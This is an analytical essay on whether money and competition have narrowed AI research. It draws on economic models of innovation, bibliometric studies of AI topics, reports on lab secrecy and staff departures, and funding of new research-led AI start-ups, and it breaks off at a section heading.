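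Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that when researchers choose between separate problems, too many crowd into the ones with the highest returns. In their example, one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1. One researcher has a 3/8 probability of solving a given problem, and adding a second raises the probability only to 1/2.

If the two researchers have only one round, the total value is the same whether they work on the same problem or split up. With a second round, splitting up is slightly better, at 2.55 against 2.50, because a valuable problem left unsolved can still be solved later. But a researcher who expects the other to choose the valuable problem gets 1.25 by choosing it too and only 0.90 by choosing the other problem, so both work on the valuable one.

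The loss in this example is small. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that in a larger version without a second round, the best allocation would produce up to about 20% more value than competition does. They think losses could be much larger when researchers keep moving from one problem to the next. The popular problems needn't be ambitious, since an easy improvement can offer the highest return per researcher.

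Patents don't solve this, because they reward whoever finds a solution and nobody owns the unsolved problem. Bryan and Lemus use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a policy must take account of inventions nobody made if it is to steer research well. In an earlier abstract of their paper, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), they warn that patents and prizes may do worse than no policy. A large prize for the best model would have the same weakness if labs could win it by refining the current method.

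### Research that pays off after the current method

Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, comes closest to addressing whether new S-curves arrive on time. He asks who will improve a technology that nobody can sell yet but that may replace the current one, such as electric cars when nearly everyone bought petrol cars.

A scientist divides time between the current technology and an alternative. Improving the current technology earns money immediately, while improving the alternative earns money only if the market later switches to it. By then, someone else may have built a better version on top of the scientist's work. The scientist would then earn nothing, though society would still benefit.

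To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent and the market has a 50% chance of switching. Each improvement raises quality by half. Acemoglu's formulas then give these shares of the scientist's time for the alternative:

| Chance that others improve on the work before the switch | Scientist's choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
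| 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 80% | 1% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% | 16% |

The more likely others are to build on early research into an alternative, the more valuable that research is to society and the less rewarding it is for the scientist who does it. Rapid progress can therefore discourage scientists from preparing for the next method. A crowded field of start-ups could neglect the alternative for the same reason, and just as badly as a few companies could.

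The gap depends on how much of the value of their work inventors can keep. It would close if later inventors had to pay everyone whose work they built on, but Acemoglu considers such a system hard to implement. Secrecy might help a lab keep its lead, but it would also stop others from building on its ideas.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is a more varied group of researchers. Some will work on the alternative because they enjoy it, are better at it or believe more strongly that the market will switch. For AI, it therefore matters whether people with unusual beliefs can get enough compute to test them, given that five labs control well over a third of the world's supply.

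### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

A field can also settle on one path because the path improves with use (economists call this increasing returns). Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that this can leave an economy with a technology that isn't the best available.

Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each further user, while technology B starts at 8 but gains 2 with each. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later user chooses it too. After ten users, A is worth 20 to the next one, but B would have been worth 28 if all ten had chosen it. If the first two users had chosen B for reasons of their own, later users would have chosen B too. Arthur found that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people avoid a technology they think others will avoid.

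Chips create a similar effect in AI. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades, until researchers began to train them on graphics chips (GPUs). Capsule networks, a more recent design for recognising images, were poorly suited to the available chips.

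Hardware can make an enormous difference. Google DeepMind researchers Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, writing for the computer-architecture group SIGARCH, compare two projects from 2012. One trained a neural network on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, and the other trained AlexNet on two GPUs.

They describe a loop in which chips favour methods built on matrix multiplication, those methods outperform others, and companies then design chips that are even more specialised for them. A new method might need half as many calculations, but if existing chips perform them at a tenth of the speed, it will take five times as long and look like a failure in any comparison of training times. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this could happen to text diffusion, an alternative to transformers that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

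Lock-in makes the two-path problem worse. Years of work on chips and software have raised path A's chance of success but not path B's. A lab comparing them today may correctly conclude that A is better, even if B would have overtaken it with equal investment. Merging the labs wouldn't necessarily change that comparison, though an owner of many labs might be more willing to pay for new chips.

But a common platform speeds up everyone who uses it. The SIGARCH article acknowledges that improvements to one kind of chip build on each other, and that researchers can compare ideas more fairly when they all use the same hardware. As a compromise, it favours making specialised chips more flexible. Nvidia did this with GPUs, making them programmable enough for work other than graphics before AlexNet was trained on them.

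### The case for a few large labs

A large company can capture more of the benefit of basic research than a small one. Suppose a new method is worth 100 to the whole industry, costs 20 to discover and is easy to copy. A company with 40% of the market gains 40, so it has good reason to pay for the research. One with 5% gains only 5 and would rather wait for someone else to do it. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that innovations are worth about twice as much to society as to their inventors, so the benefit that inventors fail to capture is a substantial problem.

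A large company may have less reason than a newcomer to replace a method that already makes it money. If a successor would earn 100 but destroy 80 of the company's existing profits, the company gains only 20, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. Size therefore helps more with research that improves the company's other products than with research that makes them obsolete.

A merger can also reduce variety when labs cost money to run. If each lab in the example of paths A and B costs 18, a race can support three labs. The two on A expect 22.5 each and the one on B expects 20, so all three cover their costs. A single owner would gain only 15 from adding B, so it would run one lab, on A. The merger saves 36 but lowers the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.5. Letina's model has the same two effects, less duplication and fewer distinct projects. If success is worth 200 to society, adding path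 B is worth 30, which exceeds its cost of 18, but the owner still won't pay for it.

Rivals may also gain by being different. In *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes*, setbacks at the technological frontier push companies into niches, and growing competition in the niches pushes them back. The search therefore shifts between the frontier and the niches over time, but this cycle can stop if results at the frontier are too disappointing.

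Sometimes the whole field should work on the best path. Dasgupta and Maskin note that a single project can be best when larger projects are more productive. The bias Hopenhayn and Squintani describe disappears if researchers can switch problems without losing anything and don't slow one another down. In that case, everyone should work on the most valuable problem until someone solves it, then move to the next. In Bryan, Lemus and Marshall's model, the planner also puts every company on one project at a time, for similar reasons.

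In the two-path example, if labs on path A succeed or fail independently, two labs on A have a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% if they split up. Independence is a reasonable assumption when success depends mainly on engineering, because one lab's failed training run is weak evidence that another's will fail. The assumption is poor when the risk is a limit in the method itself, such as a shortage of data that stops every large transformer from improving.

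## Has AI research become narrower?

Several researchers who helped create today's methods say AI research has already narrowed in the way some of these models predict. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room". He said that everyone had started doing the same thing and that the field now has more companies than ideas.

François Chollet had made almost the same complaint to Patel in June 2024. Chollet created ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning that a model can't have memorised. He said OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. In his view, it led frontier labs to stop publishing, and its success with LLMs drew in nearly all the new resources. He said that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

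The estimate of lost years depends on Chollet's view that LLMs lead away from general intelligence, and later events count against that view. He said in the same interview that existing technology had plateaued. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to his test. Chollet could fairly answer that reasoning models were the kind of new idea he was asking for, although they came from OpenAI, the company he blamed.

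Llion Jones, who co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others, told a TED AI conference that unprecedented money and talent had somehow narrowed research. According to VentureBeat, Jones thinks researchers now have to assume that three or four other groups are working on much the same idea, so they rush their papers and avoid risky projects. He said the transformer team had felt no such pressure from managers. But he also said that people have stopped looking for something better because the current technology works so well, an explanation that has little to do with money.

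All three men had something to gain from the argument. Sutskever's company, SSI, has raised $3 billion and presents its approach as different from its rivals'. Jones co-founded Sakana AI, which attracts researchers by promising them freedom to explore. Chollet was launching a prize of more than $1 million for progress on ARC, and he favoured a rival approach in which a computer searches for a short program that solves the problem. They may still be right, since people who think a field is too narrow are the most likely to start something else, but their interests are a good reason to look at what researchers publish.

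### Counting topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI papers that researchers had posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They used software to sort the papers into more than 550 topics, based on the words in the abstracts, and measured diversity in three ways:

- **Balance:** how evenly papers spread across topics.
- **Weitzman diversity:** how different the topics are from one another, whatever their size.
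- **Rao-Stirling diversity:** a combination of the two, which is highest when papers spread evenly across very different topics.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity grew and levelled off earlier. The pattern mostly held with a different topic model or with the same number of papers from each year, though some of these versions showed a decline at the end. Up to 2020, then, these measures provided better evidence that AI research had stopped diversifying than that it had narrowed.

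Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when a single topic takes up nearly all the papers, fell until about 2012 and then rose. They suggest that deep learning overshadowed other topics, and describe this as consistent with the earlier study.

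For 2012 to 2017, one of the two studies shows diversity rising and the other shows it falling, possibly because they covered different papers. Klinger and colleagues included applications of AI in other sciences, and 94% of their papers date from after 2012. Zhou and colleagues counted only papers from established AI conferences and journals. Deep learning could have narrowed the core of the field while spreading AI to new areas.

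More recently, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers published in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. For each year, they measured how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). The average difference hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost steadily, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute the fall to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI.

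This covers all of computer science, so it could simply reflect AI's growth within the field. If AI's share of computer science papers rises from 30% to 60%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 9% to 36%. The average pair then becomes more similar even if AI research is as varied as before.

Some of the similarity may also come from how people write papers. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the apparent loss of diversity in the biomedical sciences came from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions. They removed these passages for biomedicine but not for computer science, where the share of papers with the same seven sections in the same order rose from 1% to 19%.

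### A smaller share or less work?

Most of these measures use shares, which can make a growing field look as if it is abandoning its alternatives. Suppose ten research paths have 100 papers each, and later one has 10,000 while the other nine have 300 each. By a standard concentration measure, the sum of squared shares, the field has gone from the equivalent of ten equal paths to 1.6, even though the amount of work on each of the nine has tripled. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

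Real AI conferences have grown quickly too. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted accepted papers at five leading conferences by keyword:

| Papers | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 8,733 | 19,800 | 2.3 times |
| With a language-model keyword | under 340 | 3,720 | more than 10 times |
| All others | about 8,400 | 16,080 | 1.9 times |

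By this count, papers on topics other than language models nearly doubled in number but fell as a share of the total. One example is offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded attempts instead of making its own. It lost share even though, at its peak after 2022, it had 1.6 times as many papers as in 2022.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a language-model paper. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for papers on foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many uses. Such papers made up 2% of those accepted at eight conferences in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024.

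If those shares also applied to the five conferences in the other study, the number of papers on everything else would have risen from about 8,600 in 2022 to 10,900 in 2023, then fallen 13% to 9,400 in 2024. This probably overstates the decline, because five of the eight conferences the shares come from specialise in language. Still, work on other subjects may have begun to shrink.

Some subjects have shrunk. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019. Khanbayov and Kurban also found that several older tasks there, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intends, had levelled off or declined. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences, also reports flat or falling numbers of machine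 translation papers.

But translation is a task, and if LLMs do it well, researchers may reasonably stop building separate translation systems without the field losing a research path that could lead to the next S-curve. The same literature survey reports a more worrying shift from improving model architectures towards combining perception, reasoning and interaction. It is more worrying because a successor to the transformer would presumably come from architecture research.

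State space models are one such candidate. A transformer's attention mechanism needs computation that grows with the square of the length of the text, while a state space model's computation grows only in proportion to length. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3 papers with that keyword in 2023 and 42 in 2025, which is still only 0.2% of the total, though the keyword may miss some work on the same idea.

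Reinforcement learning shows that an alternative approach can keep its share of research while attention shifts to other methods. It accounted for about 6% of papers at the five conferences in both 2017 and 2025, while the number of reinforcement learning papers rose from 138 to 1,202. When developers needed a way to train reasoning models, they could use a method that many people had kept working on. However, LLMs probably account for part of the recent growth in these papers.

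Accepted papers at the five conferences grew about sixfold between 2017 and 2024, so Chollet's thousandfold increase in people since 2015 or 2016 is surely a figure of speech. But papers are a poor measure of resources, because a line of research can gain papers every year and still never get enough compute for a serious test at scale.

### Who can afford which research?

On average, companies publish a narrower range of AI research than universities do. Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers published since 2015, with and without company authors, and found that the company samples were less diverse on every measure they used.

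The difference is less clear in comparisons of individual organisations that allow for how much each one publishes. Only 5 of the 18 estimates are statistically significant, although all five suggest that companies' research is narrower. The organisations with the narrowest research include Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

Companies don't write enough papers to narrow the field on their own. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and to slightly less than a fifth by early 2020. They may influence the field more through what other researchers read and copy. Papers with company authors received about twice as many citations, and topic alone didn't explain the gap.

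Companies dominate large models much more than they dominate publishing. In a 2023 *Science* paper, Nur Ahmed found that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. Over two decades, the share of papers with a company author at leading AI conferences rose only from 22% to 38%.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found a similar change in a set of 650 notable models. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, university labs built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Among papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams.

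University researchers still have little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They can still publish. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 foundation-model papers from universities and 1,425 from companies. Among the roughly one in six papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. Only 13% of all the papers counted dealt with pretraining. Nearly half studied how finished models perform or how to run them, most often using Meta's open Llama models.

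Sutskever argues that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. He says no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, equivalent to about two of today's. A university group with four could therefore invent something as important. Patel objected that everyone adopted the transformer only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results support that objection, because the transformer had only a small lead over LSTMs in their smallest tests. A university team might invent the transformer's successor but lack the compute to show that it is better.

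It isn't obvious that a shortage of compute makes research narrower. Ahmed said that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they couldn't compete with industry. Some of them may have moved to more unusual ideas that need less compute, which would add variety. Others may have turned to studying models that companies give away. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about it and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

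### Changes inside the labs

Papers reveal less about the frontier labs than they used to. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, April 2025) relays a Financial Times report, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes details including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. According to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind responded that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that clearer rules saved researchers from wasted effort.

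A six-month delay is short compared with the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Keeping a major method secret would do far more harm, since OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. Secrecy might also make labs less alike, because they can't copy unpublished methods. Either way, secrecy weakens the studies of diversity. Klinger and colleagues expected companies to hold back mostly applied work, but DeepMind's embargo applied to papers it considered strategic.

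The most direct evidence of crowding out comes from OpenAI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several senior people left, including Jerry Tworek, who had run the reasoning models team.

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, but OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources, according to The American Bazaar, which also draws on the Financial Times. He left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. OpenAI turned down a distinct line of research while moving computing power and staff to its main product. The accounts come largely from current and former employees,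 some of whom disagreed with the decision, and don't show how much computing power OpenAI moved.

Some staff at Google DeepMind complained that the company had been too slow to follow its rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, and that three of the company's engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise AI coding. Google then reorganised the lab, which employees said brought it closer to the parent company. Neglecting the work its competitors are doing can evidently set a lab back within months.

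### Is money the cause?

Even if research has narrowed, capital may not be the reason. Researchers also converge on a method because it works better than the alternatives, because their colleagues use it, or because the standard tests favour it.

Chollet told Patel that a benchmark becomes popular when existing methods can already make some progress on it. One group reports a breakthrough, and others try to beat its score. A test that requires a completely different approach gives researchers nothing to build on, so few attempt it. This could narrow research even if every group had the same budget.

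The narrowing seems to have started before the recent investment boom. Zhou and colleagues find topics becoming more unequal from about 2012, and computer science papers became more alike between 2015 and 2022. The trend in computer science did not steepen after 2022, as it should have if the money that followed ChatGPT were the main cause. This is only moderate evidence against the role of capital, because technology companies were already spending heavily on deep learning in the 2010s.

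Lu and colleagues found that AI research lost variety more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. Far more money followed the transformer, so this fits the view that capital makes narrowing worse. But the transformer was also useful for many more tasks, which would have attracted researchers even without the money.

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed come closest to isolating a cause. They analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, using deep learning's largely unexpected success in 2012 to study how it changed who took part in AI research. Large companies and elite universities increased their presence at AI conferences afterwards, and Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to access to compute. This evidence about participation can't show whether money changed the choice of topics,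 because one method also began to work much better than its rivals in 2012.

The other studies can't separate these causes either. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. Besiroglu and colleagues found that university-only teams produced a smaller share of the research in subfields where papers mentioned compute more often. But compute-heavy methods may have spread in those subfields because they worked, and companies may have followed the results.

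A better test would compare researchers with similar interests but different resources, such as applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a public computing grant. If the winners explored more unusual methods, lack of compute would be part of the problem. If they used the extra compute to work on LLMs, more money for universities would do little to make research more varied.

For now, the case that capital narrows research depends mostly on accounts of particular decisions, and Tworek's is the clearest. But one company's decision doesn't determine what the whole field explores. If another lab funds his work on continual learning, OpenAI will have narrowed its own research without stopping the work elsewhere.

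## Where have new methods come from, and who pays for the search now?

Tworek founded Core Automation to pursue his idea himself. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* lists it among the start-ups working on continual learning. Investors have backed dozens of similar companies since 2024. Their chances of finding a new method that frontier labs might miss depend on how much money, computing power and freedom it needs.

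### Where six earlier methods came from

| Method | Organisation | Computing power for one training run | Researchers' freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | University of Toronto | 2 GPUs for five to six days | Academics who chose their own subject |
| Attention (2014) | University of Montreal | 1 GPU for about five days | An intern with his own idea for an existing project |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 8 GPUs for 3.5 days | A team that formed by itself |
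| RL from human feedback (2017) | OpenAI (then a nonprofit) and DeepMind | No published total | Safety researchers with no product to deliver |
| Reasoning models (2024) | OpenAI | Secret | A research team in a company racing its rivals |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek, backed by a hedge fund | 2,048 GPUs for about eight weeks | Staff with free use of the company's chips |

These figures leave out the failed attempts that came before each run.

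Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet with little money, but the research behind it needed funders who were willing to wait for results. Hinton had studied neural networks for decades, mostly while the field preferred other methods. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group of scientists who shared his interest.

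One of them, Yoshua Bengio, ran the Montreal lab where Dzmitry Bahdanau was an intern in 2014. Translation networks at the time compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Bahdanau's method, attention, let the network draw on whichever words in the original sentence mattered for the next word of the translation. He later recalled that he began trying out his own ideas after Bengio offered him a PhD place.

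The transformer team built a network almost entirely out of attention. Jones said the project grew out of lunch conversations and scribbles on an office whiteboard, according to VentureBeat. Google could easily afford the work, and nobody was yet competing with it to sell language models.

In RL from human feedback, people compare a model's attempts and training favours the kind they prefer. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with less than an hour of a person's time. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, with less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

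Reasoning models also grew out of published research. Google researchers showed in early 2022 that large models do better on many problems when they write out their steps. A team from Stanford and Google then trained a model on the steps it had written that led to right answers. OpenAI turned related ideas into a product while competing fiercely with other labs, so competition doesn't always stop a lab from backing something new.

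DeepSeek cut training costs partly by using only a small share of the model's parameters for each token. It estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had already bought roughly 10,000 GPUs, so the company was an outsider only in comparison with Google and OpenAI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that staff could use the chips without approval. He also said that DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention began as one young researcher's personal interest.

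Universities produced AlexNet and attention, while companies and a nonprofit produced the later methods. This is only weak evidence that companies have better ideas, because recent methods often improve models that universities can't afford to train. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is inexpensive only if you already have a model like GPT-3. Many academic researchers also moved to companies. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and hired him, Krizhevsky and Sutskever.

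New methods seem to have depended more on spare time and spare chips than on any one kind of organisation. In most of these cases, people could work on something that no customer was waiting for. But these cases are all successes, and many researchers with just as much freedom must have found nothing.

### How much computing power does a new idea need?

Sutskever told Patel that researchers can run short of ideas or of the means to test them. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small for convincing demonstrations. He thinks computers are now large enough for most tests. In support, he cites the transformer and AlexNet, and argues that even o1's reasoning was not the most compute-heavy work at the time.

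Sutskever conceded that the transformer had to be proven at scale. Patel then asked how a lab with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else.

Both could be right. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts an old method's loss above the floor by 19% and a new method's by 25%, but the new method starts out 20% worse:

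| Compute | Old method | New method | New compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20% worse |
| 10 | 81 | 90 | 11% worse |
| 100 | 66 | 68 | 3% worse |
| 1,000 | 53 | 51 | 5% better |
| 10,000 | 43 | 38 | 12% better |

A group limited to runs of up to 100 units never sees the new method win, but it does see the gap shrink from 20% to 3%, which is a good reason to try a larger run. A group that tests only at the smallest size would probably give up.

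Experiments suggest that small training runs are a good guide to refinements. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. DataDecide, a 2025 project led by the Allen Institute for AI, compared collections of training data. Of two collections, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time.

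Small training runs are less reliable for comparing different designs. In 2022 a Google team led by Yi Tay compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. Google's vision transformer, which applies the transformer to images, did worse than older networks after training on about a million pictures but better after training on 300 million.

Some methods hardly work below a certain model size. In early 2025, a Berkeley group applied the RL technique behind DeepSeek's reasoning model to a number puzzle. A model with half a billion parameters just guessed, while one with 1.5 billion learned to search for the answer. The group said the effect could be reproduced for under $30, though it started from models that another company had pretrained.

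Patel's objection is strong for a replacement for the transformer, but it doesn't show that every idea needs a frontier-sized test. In the example's units, a lab could test 50 ideas at sizes 1 and 10, the best five at 100, and the best one at 1,000. That would take 2,050 units, compared with 50,000 for testing every idea at the largest size. But the lab might discard the idea that would work best at full scale because it did poorly in the small tests.

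SSI's own course fits this pattern. In July 2026 it announced that an investment from Nvidia would increase its compute tenfold within a year. The company said its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

### What the new labs are trying

Investors call these research-led start-ups "neolabs". Some of the best known are pursuing very different methods:

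| Lab and founder | Method or aim | Money raised | Investors include | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI (Ilya Sutskever) | Secret | $7–12 billion | Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia | No product |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | RL | $1.1 billion | Flying Fish | None public |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models | Just over $1 billion | Nvidia, Bezos Expeditions | Earlier work at Meta |
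| Sakana AI (Llion Jones and others) | Designs inspired by nature | About $380 million | Nvidia, Khosla Ventures | A new type of neural network |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean and others) | AI for faster science | $1.2 billion | Radical Ventures | Too new |
| Noeri (Yejin Choi, Carlos Guestrin) | Self-improving AI | $110 million | Nvidia, Menlo | Too new |

SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel, but its current total is uncertain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion and puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook's figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. Globes also reports speculation that SSI's model can update its own parameters as it reads, which would be a form of continual learning. An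 SSI investor said in late August that a first model would appear within days, but no release seems to have followed.

Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go. Ineffable wants its systems to learn by trial and error instead of mainly from human text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Ineffable's first funding round was the largest of its kind in Europe, and that four of the six new co-founders came from DeepMind.

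World models predict what will happen next in an environment, such as how objects will move, instead of the next word in a text. In 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, researchers there trained one on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in labs it had not seen before. Meta paid for some of the early research on this alternative to language models, which LeCun now pursues elsewhere.

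At Sakana, an employee proposed the "continuous thought machine", a network whose artificial neurons synchronise in a brain-like way, and Jones gave him a week to explore it. VentureBeat reports that in his previous jobs, the employee would have expected pressure not to waste time on the idea, and that the NeurIPS conference later chose the work for a spotlight. This is good evidence that freedom produces unusual research, but the design is still far from replacing the transformer.

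Radical Ventures describes two more approaches. Inception Labs uses text diffusion, which produces whole blocks of text and refines them instead of writing one token at a time. Logical Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes work on energy-based models, which score complete candidate answers against constraints and search for the best one.

### How much money goes to alternatives?

According to Radical Ventures, which has invested in several neolabs, more than 40 of these companies raised $40 billion in three years, about $37 billion of it in the latest year. Frontier labs had raised nearly $400 billion in total.

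新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, counts $94.3 billion for 119 labs since 2024. But its count is broader and includes humanoid robots, drug discovery and the French language-model company Mistral.

Neither total measures spending on replacing the transformer. Radical Ventures puts funding for neolabs that pursue general intelligence at $15 billion. Even that figure includes neolabs founded by people who left frontier labs, and these neolabs may be using much the same methods. If OpenAI still devotes half of its compute to research, about $25 billion of the $50 billion it plans to spend in 2026 would go to research. At that rate, it would spend $15 billion on research in roughly seven months.

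Sutskever argued that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the largest labs also have to serve customers, build product features and work on many kinds of model. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised at the time. Sutskever replied that OpenAI divides that money among many projects. A focused lab could therefore give a single unusual idea more compute than OpenAI would, as Tworek's experience suggests.

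Funding for neolabs counts against the simple version of the crowding-out claim. Radical Ventures reports that quarterly funding for model developers outside the frontier labs stayed below $1 billion until early 2024. It also reports that investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. The success of LLMs has probably attracted money to alternatives as well as drawing researchers away from them. When an employer won't give researchers enough compute to test an idea they believe in, investors can now pay for the test directly.

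### The same investors and well-known founders

Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 labs in the Leonis report, more than any venture-capital firm. Its investments help labs buy its chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable runs its research on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. A lab can move away from the transformer and still depend on the same suppliers as other labs. Radical Ventures thinks a lack of guaranteed access to compute now limits these companies more than a lack of capital does.

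This dependence favors methods that suit existing chips and gives Nvidia less commercial reason to back an idea that needs few chips. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, two independent researchers, Case and Danger, tested a program that uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's original test, with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The scores are modest, and Case and Danger don't want the field to give up neural networks, but their work shows that some unusual ideas cost almost nothing to test.

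Founders also tend to come from the same few places. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 from DeepMind, which exceeds the combined total from the other three frontier labs in its comparison. These founders may have left because they disagreed with the prevailing approach, but they gained their experience on similar problems. Investors have little else to judge them by, since only 16 of the 119 labs disclose revenue and most keep their technical results private. According to 新浪科技, a lab's valuation therefore depends largely on who founded it and who else wants to join or invest.

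Probably only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier. The Leonis report describes new labs competing for them with retention offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. More money can move these people to other research paths, but it can't quickly increase their number. The new labs may also worsen the shortage at universities, which can't match such offers.

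Investors' incentives narrow the choice further. Leonis calculates the return on different labs if each were eventually worth $100 billion. A lab valued at $32 billion that still needs $15 billion would return about 2.5 times an investor's money, while one valued at $1 billion that needs another $300 million would return 87 times. Ordinary venture funds should prefer the cheaper lab, but a chipmaker or a government can gain from an expensive one in other ways.

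Yet investors will wait for a return. In the Leonis count, 60% of the money is in labs whose research is expensive to test and slow to pay off. Only 2% is in the nine labs, mainly in science, probabilistic methods and safety, whose research is also slow to pay off but cheap to test.

New labs may also find it hard to keep the value of a discovery. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* observes that openly available models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years. In Radical's middle scenario, a technology company, frontier lab or large software company absorbs a neolab's staff and technology. The buyer could give a promising method the compute it needs, or just assign the staff to its existing models.

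So far, neolabs are stronger evidence that investors will fund alternatives than that the search is broad enough. Most are too young to judge by results. Many also depend on continued enthusiasm for AI, so if it fades, investors could withdraw from frontier labs and their possible successors at the same time.

### What public computing can supply

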